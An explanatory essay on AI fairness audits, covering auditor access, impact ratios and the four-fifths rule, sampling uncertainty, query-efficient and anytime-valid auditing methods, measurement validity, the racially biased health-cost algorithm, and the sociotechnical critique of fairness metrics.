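# The limits of fairness metrics in AI audits, and the case for auditing the sociotechnical system

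## AI audits, fairness metrics and the line drawn around a system

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, and sometimes of the organisation that uses it, against stated norms or claims, such as a statute, an industry standard or a promise in the developer's marketing. Audits are long established in finance and food safety but recent in AI, where only a few laws require them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists several, including the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms, and New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, which requires yearly bias audits of software that screens job applicants. Hiring is a useful example for introducing the vocabulary of audits, because the decision is familiar and US agencies have used numerical guidelines for it since 1978.

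### Who audits, and what they get to see

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviews 341 academic audit studies, along with work by journalists, regulators and consultancies, and divides an audit into stages. The auditor decides which harm to look for and in which system, names the standard the system ought to meet, evaluates the system, and reports to whoever can act on the result. Birhane, Steed and colleagues count an evaluation as an audit only if someone separate from the engineering team performs it and its aim is accountability. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), who have performed audits under the New York law, propose a stricter definition in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, which requires public criteria and a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail. By this definition, an impact assessment is not an audit, because it produces an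 open-ended list of risks.

First-party auditors work for the company whose system they audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field with 152 respondents, reports that they usually see a great deal of the system and publish very little. In one case where the internal finding did become public, Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after its own review found that the algorithm discriminated against women.

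Second-party auditors work under contract, and their methods vary, as two audits of hiring software show. The screening company pymetrics hired academics, who examined its code and tested its performance on deliberately biased data. The consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, another screening company, by reading documents and interviewing people inside and outside the firm. Researchers objected in an open letter when pymetrics marketed its study as a "third-party audit", since the company had funded the study and its own employees had co-written it. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting its audit's results and putting the report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

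Third-party auditors, who include journalists, regulators, academics and campaign groups, have no contract with the company they audit. In the best-known case, the newsroom ProPublica examined a score, sold by the company Northpointe, that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that the score falsely flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than white defendants.

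(The words "internal" and "external" are less reliable guides. Cen and Alur call a hired auditor external, while Birhane and colleagues call the same auditor internal because a contract exists.)

How much access an auditor gets tends to depend on their contract with the company. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the system inputs and observe its outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can also examine its inner workings, such as the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Outside-the-box access covers documents, code, data, deployment details and the company's own test results. The pymetrics auditors had partial access, which falls between black-box and white-box. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) treats white-box access as open to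 first parties and possibly to second parties. Third parties typically struggle to get the information they need, as Birhane and colleagues observe, and some risk retaliation from the company once they publish.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Cen and Alur argue for black-box access as the legal minimum, since it protects trade secrets, works on any kind of model and produces evidence that can be clearly attributed to the system under test. They concede that such access cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

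*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) includes a direct comparison of what helps auditors measure fairness. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, then trained neural networks as auditors to estimate the gap between each classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries and a larger auditing network improved the estimates more than access to the classifier's internals did. When the task was to catch a developer who reported a false response, access to the internals was decisive. The fairness result is plausible because an auditor can measure a gap in outputs from the outputs themselves. But it concerns only how precisely an auditor can estimate a gap already chosen for study, and the experiments did not vary access to documents, logs or staff. Among proposals that do vary this access, *Frontier AI Auditing*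 (2026) sets out assurance levels for audits of leading AI companies. Its lowest level includes a few weeks of system queries and some non-public information, and the next adds staff interviews and extensive internal documents.

### The basic metrics, from one table

A fairness metric is a formula that compares a system's outputs or errors across groups or individuals. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and that a tool recommends some of them for interview. Suppose too that an all-knowing observer can tell who would do the job well.

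| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Recommended, would do the job well | 40 | 24 |
| Recommended, would not | 10 | 6 |
| Rejected, would do the job well | 10 | 16 |
| Rejected, would not | 40 | 54 |

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome, here a recommendation. It is 50% (50 out of 100) for group A and 30% for group B. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so group B's is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6.

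The usual standard for judging an impact ratio of 0.6 is the American four-fifths rule. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC, the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, adopted with three other federal bodies in 1978. Under the guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). Group B's ratio is below that threshold, and would have met it exactly with 40 recommendations instead of 30.

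The rule is flexible. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. If the tool had recommended five of ten people in group A and three of ten in group B, the ratio would again be 0.6, but chance could easily explain it. A low ratio also does not settle a legal claim. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) points out that the employer may then show that the test is job-related, and the plaintiff may show that an equally effective, less discriminatory one exists.

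New York City's rule adopts the impact ratio but sets no threshold for failing. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, requires auditors to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For tools that give scores, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers must publish the results. A worked example in the rule shows how sensitive the ratio is in small groups. Seven of 17 Native American women are selected, which gives a ratio of 0.789, and one more selection would have raised it to about 0.90. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but must justify the omission and still report the group's numbers.

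The federal Guidelines may not last. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that they are unconstitutional. It reasoned that the Guidelines contemplate liability for unequal effects without regard to likely intent, and so press employers to make decisions by race. The Guidelines were still in force at that point. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final action in November 2026 to rescind their interpretive portions, effective January 2027. The proposed rescission went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. New York's rule cites the Guidelines but defines the ratio itself.

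The other common measures depend on who would actually do the job well. The base rate is the share of a group that has the predicted trait, here doing the job well. It is 50% in group A, where 50 of 100 people would do well, and 40% in group B. The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the system flags, here by recommending them. The tool recommends 10 of the 50 people in group A who would not do well, or 20%, and 6 of the 60 in group B, or 10%. Predictive parity means that flagged people turn out to have the trait equally often in every group. Of those the tool recommends, 40 of 50 in group A and 24 of 30 in group B would do well. Both rates are 80%, so the tool satisfies predictive parity even though it misses the four-fifths mark on the same 200 people.

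Group B's lower false positive rate doesn't benefit its members. The tool passes over 16 of the 40 capable people in group B, compared with 10 of the 50 in group A. Selbst and colleagues illustrate the general point with résumé screening, where a false positive gives the employer a little extra work but a false negative excludes the candidate. In criminal justice, by contrast, a false positive can keep someone locked up.

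Employers never see how rejected applicants would have done the job, so a real auditor would have to estimate the last two rows of the table or leave them out. To calculate selection rates and impact ratios, the auditor needs only a record of who applied, who advanced and which group each person belongs to.

### Three places to draw the line

Every figure above describes the tool by its inputs and outputs. Computer scientists call this abstraction. A programmer who wants a list of names in alphabetical order calls a sorting routine, and needs to know only that an unsorted list goes in and a sorted one comes out. This description leaves out how the routine works, where the names came from and what anyone will do with them. Programmers could hardly build large software without abstraction, because nobody could keep all of it in mind at once.

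The abstraction boundary separates what an analysis treats as part of the system from what it leaves out. Selbst and colleagues distinguish three such boundaries, and all three apply to the hiring tool.

The narrowest line runs around the model. The model turns an encoded application into a score, and the analyst checks how well the scores match the labels in the data. Selbst and colleagues argue that nobody can define fairness inside this line, because the analyst takes the inputs and labels as given. An auditor who computes selection rates by group is already working outside it, because the calculation requires each applicant's group, which the model may never have received.

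If the line is widened to include the data, the auditor can ask where the labels came from. Suppose the developer trained the tool on past managers' ratings. "Would do the job well" then means "would have pleased those managers", and if they rated group B's workers harshly, that partly explains the 40% base rate in the table. The auditor can also ask who is missing from the data. In New York's worked example, every ratio leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or ethnicity, and the rule requires the auditor to report that number.

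The widest of the three covers the hiring process, including the recruiters who read the recommendations, the managers who interview, and the employer who sets the rules for both. This is a sociotechnical system, meaning software together with the people, rules and institutions that make it work and act on its output. If the recruiters in the invented case interview all 80 recommended applicants and hire 15 from each group, the impact ratio for hiring is 1.0, though the tool's is 0.6. If they hire 20 from group A and 6 from group B, the hiring ratio drops to 0.3, even though the tool is the same.

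An audit with a wider boundary can therefore still use numbers, and the law has applied the same ratio to both whole selection processes and individual tools. The federal Guidelines start with the total selection process for a job. If that process shows no adverse impact, the enforcement agencies usually don't examine its separate parts. New York starts with the tool and requires an audit even when the employer uses it only for early screening. The first invented case would give no grounds for complaint under the federal approach, but New York would still require the employer to publish the 0.6 ratio.

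Some things inside the widest line are harder to count, such as why recruiters overrule the tool or whether a rejected applicant can get a second review. Birhane and colleagues identified a category of academic work that examines such questions, which they call ecosystem audits. In one of these audits, researchers held workshops on child welfare algorithms with front-line workers and affected families.

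### What audits cover, and the dispute

Fairness is one of five principles that audits commonly cover. Privacy concerns what personal information a system collects, reveals or allows others to infer. Transparency concerns whether the people affected by the system, and those who oversee it, can find out that it is in use and how it reaches its results. Accountability requires that someone answers for the outcome and can correct it. Human autonomy is people's real power to decide for themselves, whether they are recruiters working with a score or applicants subject to one. New York's rule requires ratios but also touches on some of these other principles. Employers must notify candidates at least ten business days before using a tool and include instructions for requesting an alternative selection process if one is available, but they don't have to offer one.

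The dispute is over how far an auditor can judge fairness by calculating from a model's inputs and outputs. Supporters of metrics point out that a defined metric lets different auditors test different systems in the same way, at modest cost and without access to the company's files, and that a company or a court can check the result. Selbst and colleagues reply that fairness is a property of systems such as employment and criminal justice, and that ascribing it to the software alone is an "abstraction error", from which they derive five traps for designers. Other critics hold that a good score can do harm by giving the impression that an auditor has checked for discrimination and found none. Defenders of metrics can answer that a wider examination relies more on the auditor's judgement, which is open to bias and to pressure from whoever pays for the audit.

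## The case for measurement: comparable metrics and valid ones

Discrimination is hard to see in a single case. Any one applicant from group B who gets no interview may have been a weak candidate. A pattern appears only when someone compares group B's 30% selection rate with group A's 50%. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) defends simple group metrics on these grounds. It treats a metric as a diagnostic that can reveal an unnoticed disparity and give investigators a starting point. ProPublica's work on the reoffending score began this way, as did well-known audits of facial recognition software.

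Outsiders can sometimes make the comparison with very little access. Zaccour and colleagues describe a 2021 investigation by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights into an algorithm that the Dutch tax administration used to detect fraud in childcare allowance claims. The institute could not query the model and had none of the data behind its predictions. It worked from confusion matrices, which are tables that count a system's correct and incorrect predictions for each group, like the one for the 200 job applicants. Its comparison still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government. Zaccour and colleagues would like organisations to publish such tables by default. In their tests, auditors still got accurate metrics after random noise was added to the counts to protect privacy, unless the sample was small or the noise very heavy. Anyone with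 tables from successive years could also see whether a tool's disparities had grown or shrunk.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that discrimination can be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved than when people decide alone. A manager may lie about why one candidate seemed better than another, or may not know. With software, an investigator can run an experiment that is impossible with a manager, changing one feature of an application and resubmitting it to see whether the score changes.

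An investigator may also be able to inspect the developer's choices. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, which scores applicants, from the trainer, the program that builds the screener from past data. The developer gives the trainer an outcome to predict, a set of inputs and a sample of past cases. With records of these choices, an investigator can trace a gap to one of them. Suppose the investigator retrains the earlier hiring tool to predict sales instead of managers' ratings, and group B's selection rate rises from 30% to 42% while group A's stays at 50%. Then 12 percentage points of the 20-point gap come from the choice of outcome. The rest might come from the inputs or the sample, or from disadvantages that arose before anyone applied, such as worse schools.

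All of this depends, according to Kleinberg and colleagues, on laws that make developers store the training data and other components and open them to examination. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect. Tracing a gap to its cause therefore takes records that an outsider with black-box access doesn't have.

### Sampling error, and why a single value misleads

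The hiring tool's impact ratio of 0.6 came from 100 applicants in each group. Another 100 similar applicants in each group would have given a somewhat different ratio. Statisticians express this sampling error as a confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%.

The usual approximation for a ratio of two selection rates uses the logarithm of the ratio. Its standard error here is √(1/30 − 1/100 + 1/50 − 1/100), or about 0.18, where 30 and 50 are the numbers recommended. Dividing and multiplying 0.6 by e^(1.96 × 0.18), about 1.43, gives the ends of the interval. The same calculation gives very different ranges for other sample sizes, though the approximation is rough for the smallest samples.

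| Applicants per group | Recommended from A and B | Impact ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.19 to 1.86 |
| 100 | 50 and 30 | 0.6 | 0.42 to 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 500 and 300 | 0.6 | 0.54 to 0.67 |

An auditor who reports only the ratio of 0.6 makes these three findings look alike. With ten applicants per group, the data are compatible with a tool that favours group B. With 100, the tool very probably disadvantages group B, but its long-run ratio could still be above four-fifths. Of the three samples, only the one with 1,000 applicants per group is large enough for the auditor to be fairly sure that the long-run ratio is below four-fifths.

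Zaccour and colleagues measured how often such errors would mislead an auditor. They trained models on two public datasets, one of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and one of 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State. They measured each model's racial disparity on a large audit set, then repeated the audit with worse data. The share of people the parole model flagged as likely to reoffend was 7 percentage points higher among Black people than among white people. In more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, an auditor would have wrongly concluded that the model slightly disadvantaged white people. With samples of 500, this happened 25% of the time. A reversal was very unlikely when the true disparity was large, although small samples could still badly misstate its size.

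They advise computing many estimates instead of one, for example by bootstrapping. The auditor draws hundreds of random samples from the audit data, putting each record back after drawing it, and recalculates the metric for each sample. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval.

An interval of this kind allows for chance but not for bad data. When Zaccour and colleagues removed important inputs before querying a model with a large disparity, the audit understated the disparity. Synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the real ones to protect privacy, gave worse results. Records from one generator, PrivBayes, indicated parity whether the true disparity was small or large, so an auditor who received them could report a narrow interval around a wrong estimate.

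Dividing people into finer groups makes it harder to tell a real difference from chance. A comparison of two large groups has more statistical power to do this because it pools many decisions. Buyl and De Bie (2022) point out in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* that the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of traits, which reduces that power. Five traits with two values each make 32 subgroups, so 1,000 applicants leave an average of about 31 in each.

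Coarse groups can also mislead by reversing the pattern found within subgroups. Buyl and De Bie give the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, where 44% of men and 35% of women were admitted. In most of the departments they show, women had the higher acceptance rate, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, which lowered their overall rate. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. An auditor can guard against it through disaggregation, computing the measure for each department or subgroup as well as for the whole, but then needs an uncertainty interval for every figure.

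### Fewer queries, and tests that can stop at any time

Narrower intervals require more data, and an outside auditor of a commercial model may have to pay for every query. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes BAFA, a method that chooses the queries that will narrow the interval fastest.

BAFA estimates the gap between groups in how well a model ranks cases, measured by AUC (area under the curve). For a filter that scores online comments for toxicity, the AUC for a group is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment about that group scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If the AUC is 0.90 for comments about one group and 0.76 for comments about another, the gap is 0.14.

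1. The auditor takes a large pool of comments that people have already labelled, sends a small mixed batch to the filter and records the scores.
2. The auditor trains two small language models as stand-ins for the filter. Both must reproduce the recorded scores to within a set tolerance. Subject to that, the training pushes one towards the largest gap it can show over the whole pool and the other towards the smallest. These two gaps are the upper and lower bounds.
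3. The auditor finds the comments on which the two stand-ins disagree most and sends those to the filter.
4. The new scores rule out some of the remaining possibilities, so the retrained stand-ins give closer bounds. The auditor repeats the cycle until half the distance between the bounds is within a chosen margin, then reports the midpoint.

Hartmann and colleagues first tested BAFA on a filter they had deliberately biased. Its average error fell below 0.02 after 144 queries, whereas stratified sampling, which draws at random from each group in fixed proportions, needed 5,956. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini infer people's occupations from short biographies, and compared its performance for men and women. To reach the same error, BAFA needed 340 queries and stratified sampling 1,748. The difference was much smaller when an error of 0.05 was acceptable (148 queries against 212), and for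 about the first 100 queries BAFA was less accurate than simple sampling.

The reliability of the bounds depends on how well the stand-ins match the audited model. In the test with the filter, the true gap lay between the bounds more than 95% of the time. This happened less often with GPT-4.1-mini, which differs greatly from the small models, and Hartmann and colleagues treat the bounds there as a working guide instead of a guarantee. They add that even tight bounds apply only to one metric, on one set of data, at one moment. BAFA also takes a lot of computing, a drawback for a method meant for auditors with small budgets. But it needs fewer queries, which makes it more practical to repeat an audit whenever the developer updates the model.

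Hartmann and colleagues suggest declaring a violation only if the whole confidence interval lies on the wrong side of the legal standard. By that rule, a hiring tool with a ratio of 0.6 would fail a four-fifths standard with 1,000 applicants per group but not with 100. The rule protects companies from being faulted for chance results, but it also rewards those that hand over little data, because less data widens the interval and a wide enough interval can never show a violation.

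A standard significance test of a faultless system raises a false alarm 5% of the time, provided the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and looks at the result once. An auditor who looks after every answer, and stops as soon as the result seems significant, will eventually raise a false alarm. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with testing by betting, which lets the auditor choose each case based on earlier results and stop at any point.

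Suppose a system is meant to answer at least 90% of questions correctly for every sizeable subgroup of users. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, picks a subgroup that looks weak and bets that accuracy there is only 70%. Each wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.3 ÷ 0.1, or 3, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.78. If the true accuracy is 90%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7 ÷ 0.9) = 1. If accuracy is higher, the stake tends to shrink.

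By Ville's inequality, the stake then has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the auditor plays and whichever subgroups the auditor tries. A stake of 20 is therefore evidence, at the usual 5% level, that some subgroup falls below the standard. Four wrong answers out of nine would be enough, taking the stake to about 23. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations.

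Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing it. Zhou and colleagues use a separate test for whether the auditor's own search will find a weak subgroup, and a negative result shows only that this search did not find one. The result becomes evidence about the whole system if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weak subgroup that exists. The standard also sets a minimum for each group rather than requiring equal performance, so a system that answers correctly for 91% of one group and 99% of another meets it.

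### Reliability and validity

None of these methods can show whether the auditor chose the right quantity to estimate. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that many of the harms researchers attribute to biased algorithms come from this choice. As a remedy, they propose better measurement, using methods from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured things that nobody can observe directly.

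A construct is something that cannot be observed directly, such as socioeconomic status, a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. To measure a construct, a researcher has to operationalise it, which means making assumptions that link it to something observable. Someone who uses income as a proxy for socioeconomic status will misclassify a wealthy artist who earns little. The developer of the score that ProPublica investigated defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, a definition that counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest.

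Reliability is the degree to which similar inputs give similar results. Jacobs and Wallach focus mainly on test-retest reliability, meaning that a measurement should stay the same over time if the construct has not changed. They cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whose effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching is unlikely to improve that much in a year, so the fault probably lay in the measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies the same framework to language models that grade other models' work, associates reliability with random error and validity with systematic error. For example, bathroom scales that always show five kilograms too much give reliable but invalid readings.

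Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. Applying these to the impact ratio as a measure of fair hiring raises questions such as the following.

| Aspect | What it requires | A question about the impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | The results look plausible | Do tools that recruiters and applicants know to be harsh on group B get low ratios? |
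| Content validity | The measure covers the whole concept and nothing else | Does fair hiring also depend on who could do the job, or on how the employer treats those it rejects? |
| Convergent validity | It agrees with other sound measures of the same concept | Does a low ratio go with worse results for group B when auditors submit matched applications that differ only by group? |
| Discriminant validity | It doesn't track something else | Does the ratio drop when an advertising campaign brings in many unqualified applicants from group B? |
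| Predictive validity | It predicts related facts outside the formula | Do employers with low ratios receive more complaints? |
| Hypothesis validity | It supports well-founded expectations about the concept | Does a tool trained on prejudiced ratings get a lower ratio than one trained on fair ones? |
| Consequential validity | Its use has acceptable effects | Do employers raise the ratio by interviewing people they never intend to hire? |

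Some of these checks can be falsely reassuring. Two reoffending scores that both depend on arrest data will probably agree, which would hide the flaw they share.

Content validity is the hardest of the seven for fairness, which Jacobs and Wallach call an "essentially contested" construct because people hold conflicting ideas of what it means. They argue that whoever uses a metric should state which idea it stands for. This makes the choice between ideas a debate about values, which the people affected can join even though most of them couldn't join a debate about formulas. Jacobs and Wallach also accept much of the criticism of metrics. They think metrics that compare groups could express at most one or two of the four ideas of equal opportunity described by the philosopher Richard Arneson, and that a metric that leaves out justice altogether is unlikely to help remedy historical wrongs.

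In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to generative AI, where the constructs are often vaguer. They separate four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term, such as "demeaning text". The systematised concept is an explicit definition that links the term to things an observer can identify, such as sentences that compare a social group to an animal or a disease. Measurement instruments apply the definition, for instance through written guidelines for human annotators and a rule for adding up their counts. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

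Separating the definition from the instruments helps to locate a fault. Disabled people might object that the list of patterns leaves out text that calls them "inspirational". That fault is in the definition, and people can spot it without technical knowledge. A bug that drops one of the counts from the total is a fault in the instrument. If the numbers almost match those for general hostility, the fault could be in either. Wallach and colleagues complain that developers tend to go straight from the vague term to the instrument. In StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular tests for stereotypes, paid annotators had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

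Some developers reply that they already check their measures against labelled data, but Wallach and colleagues consider this only one narrow kind of validity, and the labels may themselves be unsound. Jacobs and Wallach say that validity is always a matter of degree. Wallach and colleagues say that there is no definitive threshold for enough validity, though higher stakes require a higher standard of evidence. An auditor who has to pass or fail a system must therefore judge whether the measure is valid enough, which weakens the claim that metrics keep judgement out of audits.

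### The health-cost algorithm

The best-known example of a bad proxy comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

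The score's developer had left race out of the inputs and trained the model to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year. The model predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the median score, costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. An auditor who checked calibration, meaning whether the same score goes with the same average outcome in each group, would have found almost nothing wrong.

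Obermeyer and colleagues ran the same check with health as the outcome. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Both results can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions. All the patients had insurance, but the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport and time off work, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system. Less care means lower costs, so an accurate prediction of cost understates how ill Black patients are. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, the score lacked predictive validity because Black and white patients with the same score were not equally healthy.

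Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without this gap in health. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That much-quoted figure is based on patients' actual health, which no model can predict perfectly. The team also trained new models on the hospital's data, and the results show what changing the proxy could achieve. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. But the health model was worse at identifying high-cost patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's group.

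The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Doctors had corrected far less of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have produced 26.9%.

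Defenders of measurement consider the case a success because a quantitative audit found a fault that doctors had not corrected, and its figures led the manufacturer to work on a remedy. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said he hoped developers would in future run basic audits before a product "touches a real patient". In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue instead that the model was "competently predicting the wrong thing", and that an audit that takes an institution's objective as given may certify an unjust policy. They want auditors to establish who chose the objective and what alternatives they considered.

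The study supports both readings. Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault through measurement, but they knew the model's objective, had detailed health records, and doubted that cost was a fair proxy for need. An outsider with only the scores and the bills would have found little sign of bias. Later work has reduced the data such a check needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a metric called AEquity could identify the least biased of three possible targets (total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions) from 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available. Someone still has to think of the possible targets before the metric can compare them.

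## The case for drawing the boundary around people and institutions

At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors had a say in who enrolled for extra care, so even a perfect measure of illness would not have settled who got it. Selbst and colleagues build their 2019 argument on this gap between a tool's output and what an institution does with it. They have worked on fair machine learning themselves, and they call most papers in the field excellent on their own terms. But they object to the method these papers share, which defines fairness on a model's inputs and outputs and leaves out everything around them.

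An "abstraction error" is a kind of category error, in which someone gives a thing a property that things of its kind can't have. For example, a single brick can't be roomy, although a house can. In the same way, a court can be fair, but a risk score can't be, because it is only one part of what the court does.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" uses pretrial risk assessment as its main example. This is a score that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date if released before trial. The paper describes three possible boundaries, called the algorithmic, data and sociotechnical frames, and each leads an auditor of such a score to ask a different question.

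| Frame | Inside the boundary | What an auditor would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | The model | How well do its predictions match the records of defendants it has not seen before? |
| Data | The model, its inputs and its labels | Do the records of missed court dates, or the choice of inputs, put one group at a disadvantage? |
| Sociotechnical | All of these, plus the decisions of people and institutions | Whom does the court release, release on bail or detain? |

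According to Selbst and colleagues, most fairness research had not gone beyond the data frame. But the outputs of the criminal justice system are what happens to defendants, who go home, pay bail or go to jail, rather than the predictions made about them. Selbst and colleagues argue that these outcomes determine whether the system is fair.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes five "traps", or ways of losing sight of the social context. The paper is written for designers, but an auditor who accepts the designer's boundary will repeat the designer's mistakes.

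### The framing trap and the lost guarantee

The framing trap is the failure to model the whole system over which a criterion such as fairness is supposed to hold. Suppose a vendor guarantees that detention rates for two groups will differ by no more than two percentage points if a court uses its score. The tool flags 30% of defendants in each group as high risk, so the rates would be equal if the judge detained exactly those defendants. Instead, the judge releases everyone the tool doesn't flag, plus 20% of the flagged defendants in group A and 50% of those in group B. The court therefore detains 24% of group A and 15% of group B, a difference of nine percentage points.

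| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the tool | 300 | 300 |
| Flagged but released by the judge | 60 | 150 |
| Detained | 240 | 150 |
| Detention rate | 24% | 15% |

Detention rates differ by nine percentage points, and defendants in group A are 1.6 times as likely to be in jail. An auditor who compared flag rates would find them equal. Even full access to the model's weights would not reveal the gap, because it arises in the courtroom.

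A judge can override the tool without breaking the guarantee. If the judge released 35% of flagged defendants in both groups, 19.5% of each group would be detained. But a judge can also break the guarantee while applying one rule to everyone. Suppose the judge finds the tool too cautious and detains only defendants above a higher score, which 18% of group A and 10% of group B exceed. The vendor chose its cutoff to make the two groups' rates equal and guaranteed nothing about other cutoffs. Selbst and colleagues cite evidence that judges don't follow such scores consistently, so both problems could arise in practice.

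(A wider boundary doesn't settle which measure to use. The release rates in the table are 76% and 85%, an impact ratio of 0.89, so this court would pass a four-fifths test.)

A designer who ignores the person using a score can also misjudge how to improve it. A common precaution is to leave group membership out of the inputs. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) show mathematically in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* that this can backfire when the person using the prediction is prejudiced. Suppose women average 70 on a test and men 66, but an assessor believes that men score ten points higher. A gender-blind average of 68 gives the assessor no reason to drop that belief, so they estimate 73 for men and 63 for women. Showing the assessor the separate averages would move both estimates closer to the truth.

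Gillis and colleagues also ran a lab experiment in which participants estimated people's maths scores from their age, gender and education, with the help of an average for similar people. When given gender-blind averages, participants rated men higher overall, although women had done better. When given separate averages for men and women, they showed no detectable difference. The results are preliminary. Participants misjudged how education relates to maths performance for each gender, which seems a subtler cause than a low opinion of women.

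Selbst and colleagues take a remedy for each trap from science and technology studies, the field that examines how technology and society shape each other. For this trap, the remedy is "heterogeneous engineering", the sociologist John Law's term for designing the human and technical parts of a system together. A mobile phone, for example, depends on satellites, chargers, network companies, regulators and standards bodies to make calls. A firm that designed a phone without considering data plans would make the same mistake as a vendor who leaves out the judge.

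They derive a practical rule from this. The boundary should enclose "at least one technical element and one social element", such as an institution, a regulation or a possible human action, and whoever makes a fairness claim should say which parts it covers. The vendor's guarantee does not meet this modest requirement. An auditor in the example could meet it by reporting that the tool flags both groups equally at the stated cutoff, that detention rates under this court's judges differ by nine points, and that the audit did not examine arrests or charging.

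### Portability

Programmers value code that works anywhere, and machine learning encourages this. The same kind of classifier can predict reoffending, loan default or poor job performance, because each task takes in data and produces a prediction. Fairness researchers have also designed tools for general use, including a "wrapper" intended to make any classifier fair.

Every such method rests on assumptions about its setting. Some assume that the recorded data are close to the facts that matter, while others assume that the groups are alike and that recorded differences are distortions. A method of the first kind may suit loan repayments, which a bank can observe, but fail with arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. Two courts in the same country may differ enough to cause problems. The online teaching text *Science and Technology Studies* adds that settings also change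 over time, so a model trained on managers' annual reviews from the 1960s would assess today's managers poorly.

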